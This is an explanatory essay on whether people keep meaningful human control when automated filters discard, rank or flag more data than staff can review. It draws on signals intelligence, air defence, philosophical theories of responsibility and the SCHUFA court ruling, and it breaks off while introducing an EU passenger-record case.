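# Meaningful human control when automated systems filter more data than people can review

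## How a filter comes between data and the people responsible

Intelligence agencies, air-defence units and online platforms take in data faster than their staff can read it, so they use automated filters to discard, rank or flag items before a person sees them. Some filters are simple lists of telephone numbers to watch for, while others are machine-learning models that score every item. Either way, the people who must act on the data, and who are held responsible if they act wrongly or fail to act, work from a selection they did not make. The subject here is how much control those people still have, and what would give them more.

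During the Battle of Britain in 1940, radar sites sent their reports to headquarters, where staff "filtered" and plotted them before passing them on to the fighter squadrons. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) stress how much this arrangement depended on the expertise of the staff. A commander who doubted the plot could in principle ask the person who had drawn it. Software now does much of this work, and where it does, the commander no longer has that person to ask.

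The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The UK government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, objected in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this promise settled very little, since even a fully autonomous weapon has a person who set its mission parameters. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out such minimal control. Article 36 (2015) later described the minimum as more than a person "pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Diplomats and campaigners adopted the phrase within a year or so, and it has since spread well beyond weapons, though Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found no universally accepted definition. Theories of it compete, but it broadly means that people can shape the outcome for good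 reasons and answer for it, rather than merely being present or signing off.

### From collection to action

*Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, gives a detailed though simplified public description of how the National Security Agency (NSA) filters intercepted communications. One telephone call is enough to show the steps.

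Suppose the call goes from France to Yemen. It shares its channel with a lot of other traffic, so equipment at the interception point has to take in the whole stream, convert it to digital form and separate out the individual calls. A filter then compares each call with what the committee terms a discriminant, a precise description of the items to keep. One of the committee's examples is "All telephone calls from France to Yemen", and a filter using that discriminant keeps the call. If the discriminant had named Somalia instead, the equipment would have discarded the call within minutes or hours, and no person would ever have known about it.

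The surviving call goes into a database, where it may later produce an alert, an item that the filter passes to a person for attention. For instance, NSA analysts can set up standing queries, searches that run every day and report new events connected with their active targets. An analyst who receives such a report reviews the call by looking up who else has used the number and what other databases hold on it. If the call seems to matter, the analyst writes it up for other analysts or for policymakers who may act on it. The record then stays in storage until someone or a retention rule deletes it.

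In this model, the NSA stores data before reviewing it, but not every organisation does. The order matters because people cannot go back to data that has been deleted. If a country with no known nuclear weapons suddenly tests one, old records that nobody cared about become worth reading. The National Research Council gives this as one reason for keeping data in bulk.

Stored data may still go unread. The committee understood from its briefings that most of the data the NSA incidentally gathers about Americans goes unexamined, because no analyst's query ever returns it. The query is in effect another filter after the first. The committee counts data as "collected" only once the agency has stored it, a definition that differs in some ways from the NSA's own. Under the committee's definition, a call that the machine examined and dropped was never collected, so an inspector who samples only collected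 data will miss everything removed by the first filter, which may remove more than any later step.

An air-defence battery goes through much the same sequence in seconds. According to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), Israel's Iron Dome uses radar to identify rockets and artillery shells up to 70 kilometres away. A split second after detecting one, the system sends a recommended response to an operator, who must immediately decide whether to fire.

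### Discarding, ranking and flagging

What a reviewer cannot see depends on which of three things the filter does.

Discarding removes the item and, in most designs, any sign that it existed. The National Research Council committee imagines investigators who find an email address on an arrested terrorist's smartphone and tell the filter to save only messages to or from that address. If the man also had a second address, the filter would discard the messages to it, and nothing on the analyst's screen would show that they were missing. A narrow rule does, however, protect the privacy of many people who have nothing to do with the investigation. The committee treats the choice as a trade-off between intruding on their privacy and possibly missing threats that nobody knew about when the data came in.

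Ranking keeps every item, but those low on the list may go unread. If an analyst has time for only the top forty, the forty-first is effectively hidden, although someone with more time could still open it. The effective cut-off therefore depends on staffing. When half the team is ill, more items go unread even though the filter has not changed. A ranking without scores also does not show how much the items differ. The top item may be far more suspicious than the next or barely different from it, and there is always a top item, even on a day when nothing of interest has arrived.

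When a filter flags items, it raises an alert for each one that scores above a threshold. Reviewers cannot tell which unflagged items fell just short of the threshold and which scored nothing, so an analyst who wanted to look beyond the alerts would not know where to begin. Reviewers who see only flagged items also have little chance to learn what ordinary traffic looks like, which they need to know to judge whether a flagged item is really unusual.

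Working systems usually combine these operations. In the NSA model, the equipment discards some data at the point of interception, and standing queries later flag some of what remains. Even an analyst who reviews the unflagged records therefore sees only what the equipment kept.

### Four stages of automation, and where the rules put the person

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes such systems in terms that engineers and psychologists still use. It distinguishes four stages at which a machine can take over part of a task: acquiring information through sensors, analysing it (for example, by scoring it or inferring what it means), choosing among possible courses of action, and carrying out the one chosen. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system may be almost fully automatic in gathering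 and analysing data while people make all the decisions and carry them out.

A filter works in the first two stages. A rule that drops calls at the interception point is part of acquiring information, and a model that scores and ranks the remainder is part of analysing it. Neither chooses or carries out any action, but the filter may still be more than a convenience, and the person who comes afterwards may not be fully in charge. As Parasuraman and his co-authors wrote, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The analyst now judges what the filter lets through instead of searching the data.

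Most rules about human control apply after filtering, at the stages of choosing and acting. The usual terms also focus on those stages. A person is in the loop if the system does not act until that person approves, and on the loop if the system acts unless the person stops it. Iron Dome, which waits for a command to fire, is an in-the-loop system. Bode and Watts classify a system that picks its own target and then waits for approval as on the loop, because the operator only reacts to the machine's choice, although the definitions above would put it in the loop. They add that the difference can disappear at machine speed, when approval becomes a brief chance to veto. Human Rights Watch likewise counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter. These disagreements are about how much time and attention the person has at the moment of action. Under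 either definition, an operator can be in the loop without knowing anything about what the system removed earlier.

A 2011 British doctrine note, which Article 36 quotes at length, shows how easily the stages before an attack decision can be overlooked. The note describes an unmanned aircraft that watches an area for a particular type of target and reports to a supervisor when it finds one. If a person then authorises an attack, the note treats it as no different from an attack by a manned aircraft, provided the person believes it lawful "based on the information available". But the aircraft has already determined what information is available. Article 36 objected mainly to the next step in the note, an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data, and its conditions for meaningful control included a positive action by a human operator to start each attack.

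Its conditions did cover some earlier stages of the pipeline. Operators and planners were to have adequate information about the target area and to know why the system had suggested any specific object as a target. A filter that dropped evidence of civilians nearby would violate the first condition. The second covers only the objects that the system suggested, and no condition requires an explanation of what it considered and left out. A year later, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) came closer to this problem in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which points out that control in military usage includes a series of processes that starts well before an attack, with intelligence collection and the analysis of context. UNIDIR asked whether meaningful human control was equally necessary in every one of these processes, and left the question open.

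Civilian rules show a similar pattern. EU law on copyright and on digital services requires qualified staff in online content moderation, but Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that these staff become involved only after the initial decision, which may be automated. That can work when someone notices the decision, such as a user whose post has disappeared. But when an intelligence filter drops a message, nobody notices or complains. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, published a checklist on human intervention in May 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the EDPS wants organisations to give operators the authority to override, suspend or disregard automated outputs. That authority is useful when a system raises an alert, but when it silently discards an item, the operator has no output to override. The EDPS (2026) also warns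 that how well oversight works depends heavily on its design and on how an organisation puts it into practice.

### A centre with a million items a day

In an invented example, a centre receives 1,000,000 items a day, which could be messages, sensor readings or travel records. Of these, 50 are genuine, meaning they are the kind the centre is looking for. The base rate, the share of all items that are genuine, is 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. The figure of 50 is an assumption, since a real centre would know only about the genuine items it had found.

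The other terms describe how a filter performs on such a stream. Its detection rate is the share of genuine items that it flags, so a filter that flagged 40 of the 50 would have a detection rate of 80 per cent. The ten it failed to flag are misses. A false alarm is an alert on an item that is not genuine, and two different percentages describe how common false alarms are. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-genuine items that the filter flags, here a share of 999,950. Precision is the share of alerts that are genuine. Analysts notice precision, because they work on alerts and never see the full million items, but the filter's developer may well quote the false-alarm rate. When genuine items are this rare, a filter can have a very low false-alarm rate even if most of its alerts are false alarms.

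Ten analysts work at the centre, each for 480 minutes a day. A proper review takes 12 minutes, so each analyst can review 40 items a day and the whole team 400. To read everything, the centre would need 25,000 analysts. If the ten picked their 400 items at random, they would find a genuine one about once in fifty days. They therefore need a filter, but with any filter at least 999,600 items a day will go unread.

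Reviewing all 50 genuine items would take only ten of the team's eighty hours, so the main difficulty is getting those 50 into the 400 that analysts open. A cautious filter that flags anything faintly suspicious will catch more of them, but it may also raise far more than 400 alerts, and then the analysts must leave some unopened or spend less than the allotted 12 minutes on each. A stricter filter keeps the number of alerts manageable but misses more genuine items. The number of genuine items that reach an analyst therefore depends heavily on a threshold that somebody set before the day's first item arrived, and that person may not work at the centre.

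## What makes human control meaningful

Philosophers and legal scholars have tried to specify what people need in order to shape an outcome for good reasons and answer for it. They disagree most about who can have this control. The question is practical for a filter because the analyst who reads the alerts may never meet the official who sets the threshold.

A case at the invented centre illustrates the disagreement. The filter flags three messages in which a man orders large amounts of fertiliser, an ingredient in some home-made bombs. A fourth message, from a letting agent, shows that he has just rented a farm, but the filter has discarded it under a rule that drops commercial mail. The centre passes the alert to the police, who detain him.

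Three people could have been involved in this. The approver forwards every alert without opening it. The reviewer spends the full 12 minutes on the three messages and forwards them because they seem suspicious. The rule-setter never handles alerts, but he wrote the rule about commercial mail and regularly audits samples of what the filter flags and discards. The police detain the man whether his alert goes to the approver or to the reviewer.

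### Guidance control

Much of the theory comes from an older debate about free will. In a 1998 book, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what control people must have over an action to be morally responsible for it, given that everything they do may have ordinary physical and psychological causes. Their answer was "guidance control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises their theory that a person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it was moderately responsive to reasons and was the person's own.

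A process is responsive if a person using it would recognise strong reasons to act differently and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Phobias can stop people from acting on reasons they recognise. An agoraphobic may accept that he ought to go out to help someone in the street, but still stay indoors. A process is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which means understanding, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. People who knowingly settle an important question by tossing a coin have taken responsibility for relying on chance, so they cannot shift the blame for the result onto the coin. Victims of brainwashing have not taken responsibility for the process that produces their actions.

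The approver's process is not responsive to reasons. He would have passed on the alert even if the letting agent's message had been at the top of it. But the habit is his own, much as the coin toss is the tosser's own, so he is responsible for adopting it and for its predictable consequences.

The reviewer has guidance control over her recommendation, because she would have read the fourth message and let the matter drop if it had been in front of her. Whether she has guidance control over the detention depends on where the process begins. The process is responsive to reasons if it begins when she opens the alert, but not if it begins with the filter, because no fact about the farm could have got through the filter. Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with what goes on in one person's mind, and their theory does not settle where the process begins. The rule-setter has guidance control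 over his rule, which he wrote for reasons and would change for better ones, but the detention is a distant effect of that rule.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people, the software and the interface between them as one decision-making system, and set two conditions for that system to be under meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To make "respond" precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer win a Wimbledon final and concludes that he is this year's champion. In fact the broadcaster was showing last year's match during a rain delay, though Federer then goes on to win this year's as well. The viewer's belief is true, but he would have held it even if Federer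 had lost, so he does not know it. In the same way, a method M tracks a fact P only if two conditionals hold:

- if P were false, M would not indicate P;
- if P were true, M would indicate P.

In their military example, P is that children are present at a target. At the centre, P could be that the man has an innocent explanation for his purchases. He has one, but the system does not indicate it, so the second conditional fails.

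A system can get good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. A filter could likewise do well for months because the people of interest happened to use one network provider, and then fail when they changed providers.

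Besides registering the facts, tracking also requires the system to change its behaviour when the reasons of the relevant people change. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classic control theory in engineering, which concentrates on the causal link between a controller and a machine. The tracking condition mainly concerns whether the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons, even when nobody is operating it.

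A system can fail once and still meet the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that probabilistic systems can meet it, and that someone must judge how reliable a system needs to be for a given purpose. A rule that dropped one innocent explanation a year might be reliable enough, but it would not be if it dropped most of them.

The tracing condition has two parts, and at least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet both. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

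On this account the approver contributes nothing, since the system would behave the same way without him. The reviewer improves tracking when an alert contains enough evidence to expose a false alarm, but not when that evidence is in mail the filter discarded. She knows she will have to answer for her recommendation, but if she believes the filter passes on everything relevant, she does not understand the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

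The rule-setter is the best candidate for exercising meaningful control over the filter. The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons the system must follow, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly include designers, legislators and policy-makers. The rule-setter's audits can make it possible to verify that the filter responds to the relevant reasons. If he understands what his rule discards, and accepts that a wrongly detained man may fairly blame him for the detention, the filter may be under meaningful human control even though he has never heard of the man. But if he assumes that reviewers will catch his mistakes, and they assume that he has not made any, nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

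Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, and is culpable for that reason. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that relevant reasons, once weighed, do not always favour one course of action. This may be true of the rule about commercial mail, which protects the privacy of thousands of uninvolved people but sometimes removes a message that would have cleared a suspect. If the reasons leave the choice open, no setting of the filter is the one that tracks them, and somebody still has to choose the setting.

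### Control at the point of use

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* starts from the duties that law and ethics impose in war and derives three roles that people must keep. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians or causing excessive collateral damage. As an "accountability attractor", a person meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks international law. As a "moral agency enactor", a person ensures that no machine takes the decisions that affect people's lives, physical integrity or property. Control is meaningful only if people fill all three roles in every case.

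The approver is not a fail-safe, because he would not notice a failure. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026), a later work on software that recommends targets, calls this kind of arrangement a "procedural façade of control", even where a human signs off on every action. The approver attracts accountability in the loose sense that his name is on the file. He hardly enacts moral agency, since he has made no judgement about the man.

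The reviewer has made a decision about this man. She is also a fail-safe against false alarms that she can recognise from their contents, but this is not one of them. She can plead that she had no way of knowing about the farm. The rule-setter has never made a decision about this man and cannot step in before the police act. An audit might reveal the error, but probably after the detention. None of the three people fills every role. A reviewer and a rule-setter might do so together if the reviewer could find out what the rules had removed while there was still time to act on it.

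Bode and Watts reach a similar conclusion from studying 28 air-defence systems and accidents in which such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They list three prerequisites for meaningful control: a functional understanding of how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses; a sufficient understanding of the situation; and the ability to scrutinise the system's decisions instead of over-trusting them. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts consider control at the point of use more decisive than anything done during research and development.

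Their word "capacity" matters for the approver. If he has the training and 12 minutes for each alert, he could scrutinise the machine and is negligent for not doing so. If his managers allow him only a few seconds, he lacks the capacity, and the failure is largely theirs. The reviewer has the capacity but does not adequately understand the situation, because she does not know about the farm. Whether she has functional understanding depends on whether anybody told her that the filter drops commercial mail. The rule-setter understands the filter better than anyone, but he knows nothing about the situation and is absent at the point of use. Bode and Watts would therefore find no meaningful control over this detention, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven might find it in the rule-setter.

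### Why careful review is not enough

All these accounts imply that reading alerts carefully does not by itself give a person control over what happens. The reasoning has three premises:

1. A person controls an outcome only if, through that person, the outcome responds to the relevant reasons.
2. A reviewer can respond only to reasons that reach them.
3. The filter settles which reasons reach the reviewer.

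Review alone therefore does not give control over the outcome, even if the filter happens to pass on everything relevant. In that case, the outcome responds to the relevant reasons partly because of the filter and the people who set it, and the reviewer could not tell if the filter began to leave something relevant out.

Control can also be defined without requiring responsiveness to reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a person controls whether an outcome occurs if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and not otherwise. By that test even the approver has control, since the police would not have detained the man if he had withheld the alert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that a person can have this much causal influence and still only be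 pushing a button by reflex when a light goes on. The disagreement is partly verbal, but only the more demanding definition explains why anyone would want a person involved. If the approver's decisions do not depend on anything about the cases, he offers the man no more protection than automatic approval would.

Himmelreich's definition does not help the reviewer when the filter misses something. If the discarded message had been a genuine item, such as a plan for an attack, no alert would have appeared, and neither the approver nor the reviewer would have had anything to approve, refuse or question. For a miss, the argument does not need the premise about reasons, because neither of them had even causal control.

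Judges decide on the evidence that the parties bring and are still thought to control their verdicts, so one might object that the premise is too demanding. Fischer and Ravizza also require only moderate responsiveness, which is compatible with some ignorance. But a judge has two opposing parties, each with an interest in producing what the other left out, and can often ask for more. The reviewer at the centre has neither advantage. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* gives the lack of a complete picture, short decision times and the biases that a display can induce as reasons why merely having an operator in the "kill chain" is too loose a test.

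A reviewer can respond only to reasons that reach her, but these can include general facts as well as facts about the particular case. The reviewer did not know that this man had rented a farm. She could have known that the filter drops commercial mail, that letting agents send commercial mail, and that people who buy fertiliser often have land. Those general facts would have given her a reason to make inquiries before passing on the alert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who use a system have a duty to check whether it lets them do what they ought to do, and that its designers have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. A reviewer who knows the filter's blind spots and can act on that knowledge has more control than one who only reads what arrives. She is also doing more than reviewing alerts, so her case is not an exception to the conclusion.

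The premise that the filter determines which reasons reach the reviewer is the easiest to weaken. She may learn of others from a colleague in the police or another database. The filter also determines less if it ranks items instead of discarding them, since she can still open the low-ranked ones. But the team can read only 400 of the day's million items, so other sources would have to be very good to make up for the filter. The premise is therefore close to true for a system that discards most of its input, but less true with each independent source reviewers can consult.

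### Control through the filter's rules

The most serious reply to the argument is that the reviewer's lack of control doesn't matter, because whoever designs and commands the filter has control instead. The Dutch government took a similar position on autonomous weapons, holding that commanders exercise sufficient control when they plan an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the general principle that a person can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand. The reply is even more attractive for a filter than for a weapon, because the rule-setter's decisions affect all of the million items that arrive in a day, whereas a reviewer deals with 40. A centre that wants to detect more threats will usually gain more from improving its rules than from urging its analysts to concentrate.

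Critics answer that such control is too remote from the individual case. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that planning may be enough when commanders know of the targets in advance and can map them with reasonable certainty, but it is not enough for targets that turn up later. The Israeli Harpy NG, for example, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to destroy. In that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school. The state that launched the weapon would still have a duty of care towards the children, but would no longer have anyone who could act on it.

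Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven share part of this worry. They doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge things like how the weapon will behave in a particular battlespace and whether the enemy can tamper with its software. Formally accepting responsibility does not give the commander that knowledge.

The rule-setter at the centre has one advantage over the commander. He deals with a similar stream of messages every day, so he can estimate how often his rule removes something important, and change it. This gives him real control over rates, such as the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which are most of what matters to a director who must answer for missed attacks. But the rule-setter could not have known that this message would matter to this man, who has little reason to be content with a low average error. The reply therefore holds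 for the filter's overall performance but not for the single case. Control over the case requires someone who can examine the data behind the alert before the police act.

### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

If the man sues, or an inquiry follows, someone will ask who is to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn can create a "responsibility gap", because they can behave in ways that nobody could predict or control well enough to be fairly held responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how this gap could arise in criminal law. After an unlawful strike by an autonomous weapon, the commander could plead that its behaviour was unforeseeable, and the programmers that they had a limited role and could not test it for every battlefield. Since most war crimes require intent or knowledge, a court may have to acquit them all. Amoroso and Tamburrini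 think state compensation would not fill the gap, because it repairs harm whereas criminal law condemns the person responsible for it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that nothing can meet this definition. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it, which contradicts the condition that no human can be blamed.

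They also explain why gaps seem to exist. Sometimes people assume that blame is fitting when the harm was an accident. In other cases they overlook those who are only indirectly to blame. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but he is to blame for getting into the car. With machines, the indirect blame may fall on someone other than the operator. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a system does, from "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. The reviewer is an operator with a good excuse, while the rule-setter is an enabler who is to blame if he wrote the rule carelessly or ignored what his audits showed. If he took proper care, the detention may be a misfortune for which nobody is to blame.

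The formal argument depends on a close link between whether blame is fitting and whether there is a reason to attribute it. A defender of responsibility gaps could argue that the link is weaker, and that a wrong may call for blame even when there is nobody to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that other conceptions of a responsibility gap are useful. Their argument also does little to help a prosecutor, because blame that is morally deserved may still be impossible to prove in court. Its main value is that it shifts attention from the aftermath of a wrong to the system.

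They want people to worry instead about a control gap. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over events falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least to imitate. By moral control they mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack that ability, but its makers can still build it to behave as though it had enough of it. On their account, the shortfall is measured by risk, so a control gap exists when an agent exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its kind. A simple keyword rule is hardly an agent in their sense, but it is easy to apply the same test to the centre's filter by asking how often it drops messages that would clear a suspect, and what happens to the people concerned. Those with the power to close the gap have a duty to do so, whether or not anything has yet gone wrong.

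Blame can also land on the wrong person, a problem that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where much of the blame fell on the operators, who had not realised that a valve was stuck open. A light on their panel had gone out when the valve received the command to close, and they had no direct indication of whether it had closed.

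An inquiry will find three suspicious messages and the reviewer's recommendation to act on them, but it may find no trace of the fourth message and no reason to call the rule-setter. Kozlovski distinguishes being accountable, or open to blame, from being answerable, or able to explain and justify what was done. The reviewer is answerable for her judgement of the three messages, but she cannot explain why there was no fourth. An organisation that makes her accountable for the whole outcome therefore exposes her to blame for something she never controlled.

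The tracing condition does not allow such an arrangement. Kozlovski gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Naming the safety driver as responsible would not have satisfied the condition. The driver would also have needed suitable training and a car that made it feasible to act on that responsibility.

Fear of blame can weaken control. Amoroso and colleagues describe an operator who expects to be blamed personally if an override goes wrong but can blame the machine after following a bad recommendation. This gives the operator an incentive to approve the machine's recommendations. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility may help with the responsibility gap. It would at least draw attention to the rule-setter and the managers, though an organisation could also use it to avoid asking which of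 them should have acted.

### Two kinds of sceptic

Some sceptics think that adding a person can make results worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did worse in tasks that involved making decisions and better in creative tasks. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination gained when it was not. If that pattern persists, human review could become more harmful as models improve.

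This evidence weakens the case for adding a human reviewer simply to reduce errors. How far it applies to the centre depends on the task. No analyst can search a million messages as well as a filter can, but an analyst may still be better at judging whether three messages about fertiliser amount to a threat, at least if the analyst can also read the fourth. The evidence also concerns performance, and someone may reasonably accept slightly more errors to have a person who can explain and reconsider a decision, though it would be dishonest to defend that choice as the more accurate one. The evidence does not count against the rule-setter's kind of control, which can include deciding that the machine should handle some items alone.

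Other sceptics think that claims of human control hide its absence. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". They call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and object to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, where the phrase makes literal sense, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. In most decision systems, nothing flows back. The centre has the same weakness if the reviewer's findings never reach the rule-setter. The reviewer could reject the same kind of false alarm every day for a year, and the filter would keep raising it.

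Even supporters of the requirement have admitted that it lacked content, as Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) did in the title of *Filling the Empty Box*. In their later article, they count the term's "constructive ambiguity" among the reasons for its success, because it allowed states with different positions to keep negotiating. That ambiguity also allows almost any organisation to say it complies.

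The tests in this literature are specific enough to expose some of those claims. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is of it. At the centre, one could remove the approver for a week and find that the same alerts reached the police. Removing the reviewer would let through the false alarms she normally stops, but it would not change which messages the filter discards.

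## When filtering counts as deciding

If the approver forwards every alert, the filter has in effect decided whom the police will hear about, even though his name is on each file. Few real employees are as careless as the approver or as thorough as the reviewer, so it is usually harder to tell whether the person or the machine decided. Courts and legal scholars have proposed several tests, most of which are based on how much the person who signs relies on the machine and what that person could have done differently.

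### Control over a machine's advice

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. A decision-support system only gives people information or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to them, so it might seem to raise no problem of control. Amoroso and colleagues argue that it does, and that the requirement of meaningful human control should extend to such systems. They start from a 2021 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants people to be able to assess whether an autonomous weapon is confined to legitimate targets, and to intervene if it is not. Their parallel requirement for decision support is that the people deciding must be in a position to:

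- assess whether the system's perceptual inferences are true (for example, that an object on the radar is a missile);
- form considered and well-informed judgements about its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them;
- filter the information and advice it provides.

At the invented centre, the reviewer can do all this for the alerts she opens, as far as their contents allow. The requirement is harder to apply to the 999,600 items that nobody reads. It depends on a machine offering advice that a person then sifts, but here the machine sifts first and gives no advice about the items it leaves unflagged. One could stretch the requirement by treating the lack of an alert as an inference that the item is of no interest. Someone would then have to be able to check that inference, and no reviewer at the centre can. Amoroso and colleagues do not go this far, since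 they are mainly concerned with recommendations that people accept too quickly.

Amoroso and colleagues trace much of that haste to a shortage of time, which can come from the situation itself or from the organisation. Nuclear early warning is their example of the first kind. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and some strategists hope that AI would detect a launch sooner and so give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would need extra time to check the warning, which could use up all the time gained. A system with an excellent average record can still raise a rare false alarm, it may make mistakes that no human observer would make, and it may be too opaque for anyone to see quickly why it raised the alarm.

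An induced shortage of time arises when superiors expect people to keep pace with the machine, as press reports say happened to Israeli officers reviewing computer-generated targets in Gaza. The centre's director could easily create one. The ten analysts have 4,800 minutes a day between them, so if the director lowered the threshold until the filter raised 4,800 alerts a day and insisted that staff clear them all, each alert would get an average of one minute. The director could reverse this the next morning, but no manager could reverse a shortage caused by a missile's short flight time.

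The distinction therefore affects which remedies work. Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems that slow people down when the stakes are high, explicitly dividing responsibilities along the chain of command, and training people to be sceptical of the machine. These measures can do a lot to counter pressure from superiors, but they help much less when a missile is already in flight. The centre's unread items fall somewhere between the two cases. Ten people cannot read a million items however their managers behave, but somebody chose how much to collect and how many people to employ.

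### A score that settles the outcome

A court has ruled on a similar question about credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

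The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a credit score could be such a decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for the score's effect, the German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another party "draws strongly" on it in this way.

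The judges were also worried about a loophole. If the score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would owe OQ no special explanation, because the bank would have made the decision. But the bank generally would not have the information to explain the score. The reviewer at the centre would be in the bank's position if someone asked her why the man's file contained no message about a farm.

The ruling does not ban scoring. Organisations may still make fully automated decisions if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. One of these conditions must be met even if someone else signs off on the decision.

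The centre could apply this test to its alerts using its own files. Only 50 of the day's items are genuine, so even a perfect filter that filled all 400 places would send the analysts 350 false alarms. Careful analysts will forward some of these, as the reviewer did with the fertiliser orders, but they ought to reject most. If they forward 390 of the 400, they are drawing strongly on the filter, and by the court's reasoning its flag is the decision. If they forward 60, the flag has mainly determined which items they look at.

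Conscientious reviewers will agree with nearly every alert when genuine items are common and the filter is accurate, so a high agreement rate does not by itself show that they are deferring to the filter. The CJEU's test was whether the banks depended on the score, so it did not ask whether they had good reasons to follow it. A bank may be right to depend on a score, but someone must then be able to explain the score to the customer.

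The filter determines the outcome for every unread item. In this respect, unread items resemble OQ's application more closely than the alerts do, since a score below a certain level nearly always led to refusal. But the regulation also requires a significant effect on the person concerned, and for almost everyone whose messages go unread, the effect is that the authorities leave them alone. If the filter misses a plan for an attack, the victims suffer, but the filter made no decision about them. The man with the farm did suffer from a discarded message, but the rule that removed it sorted mail by type and did not evaluate him, so a court might not regard it as a decision about him. In any case, the regulation does not cover police work against crime, which falls under a separate EU directive. The centre could use the SCHUFA test as a guide, but the ruling would probably not bind it.

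### Human review of matches

The CJEU had already considered a system much more like the centre. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passenger records to a national unit, which automatically compares them with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit's staff must individually review each match before passing it to the police or another authority. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that implemented this system.

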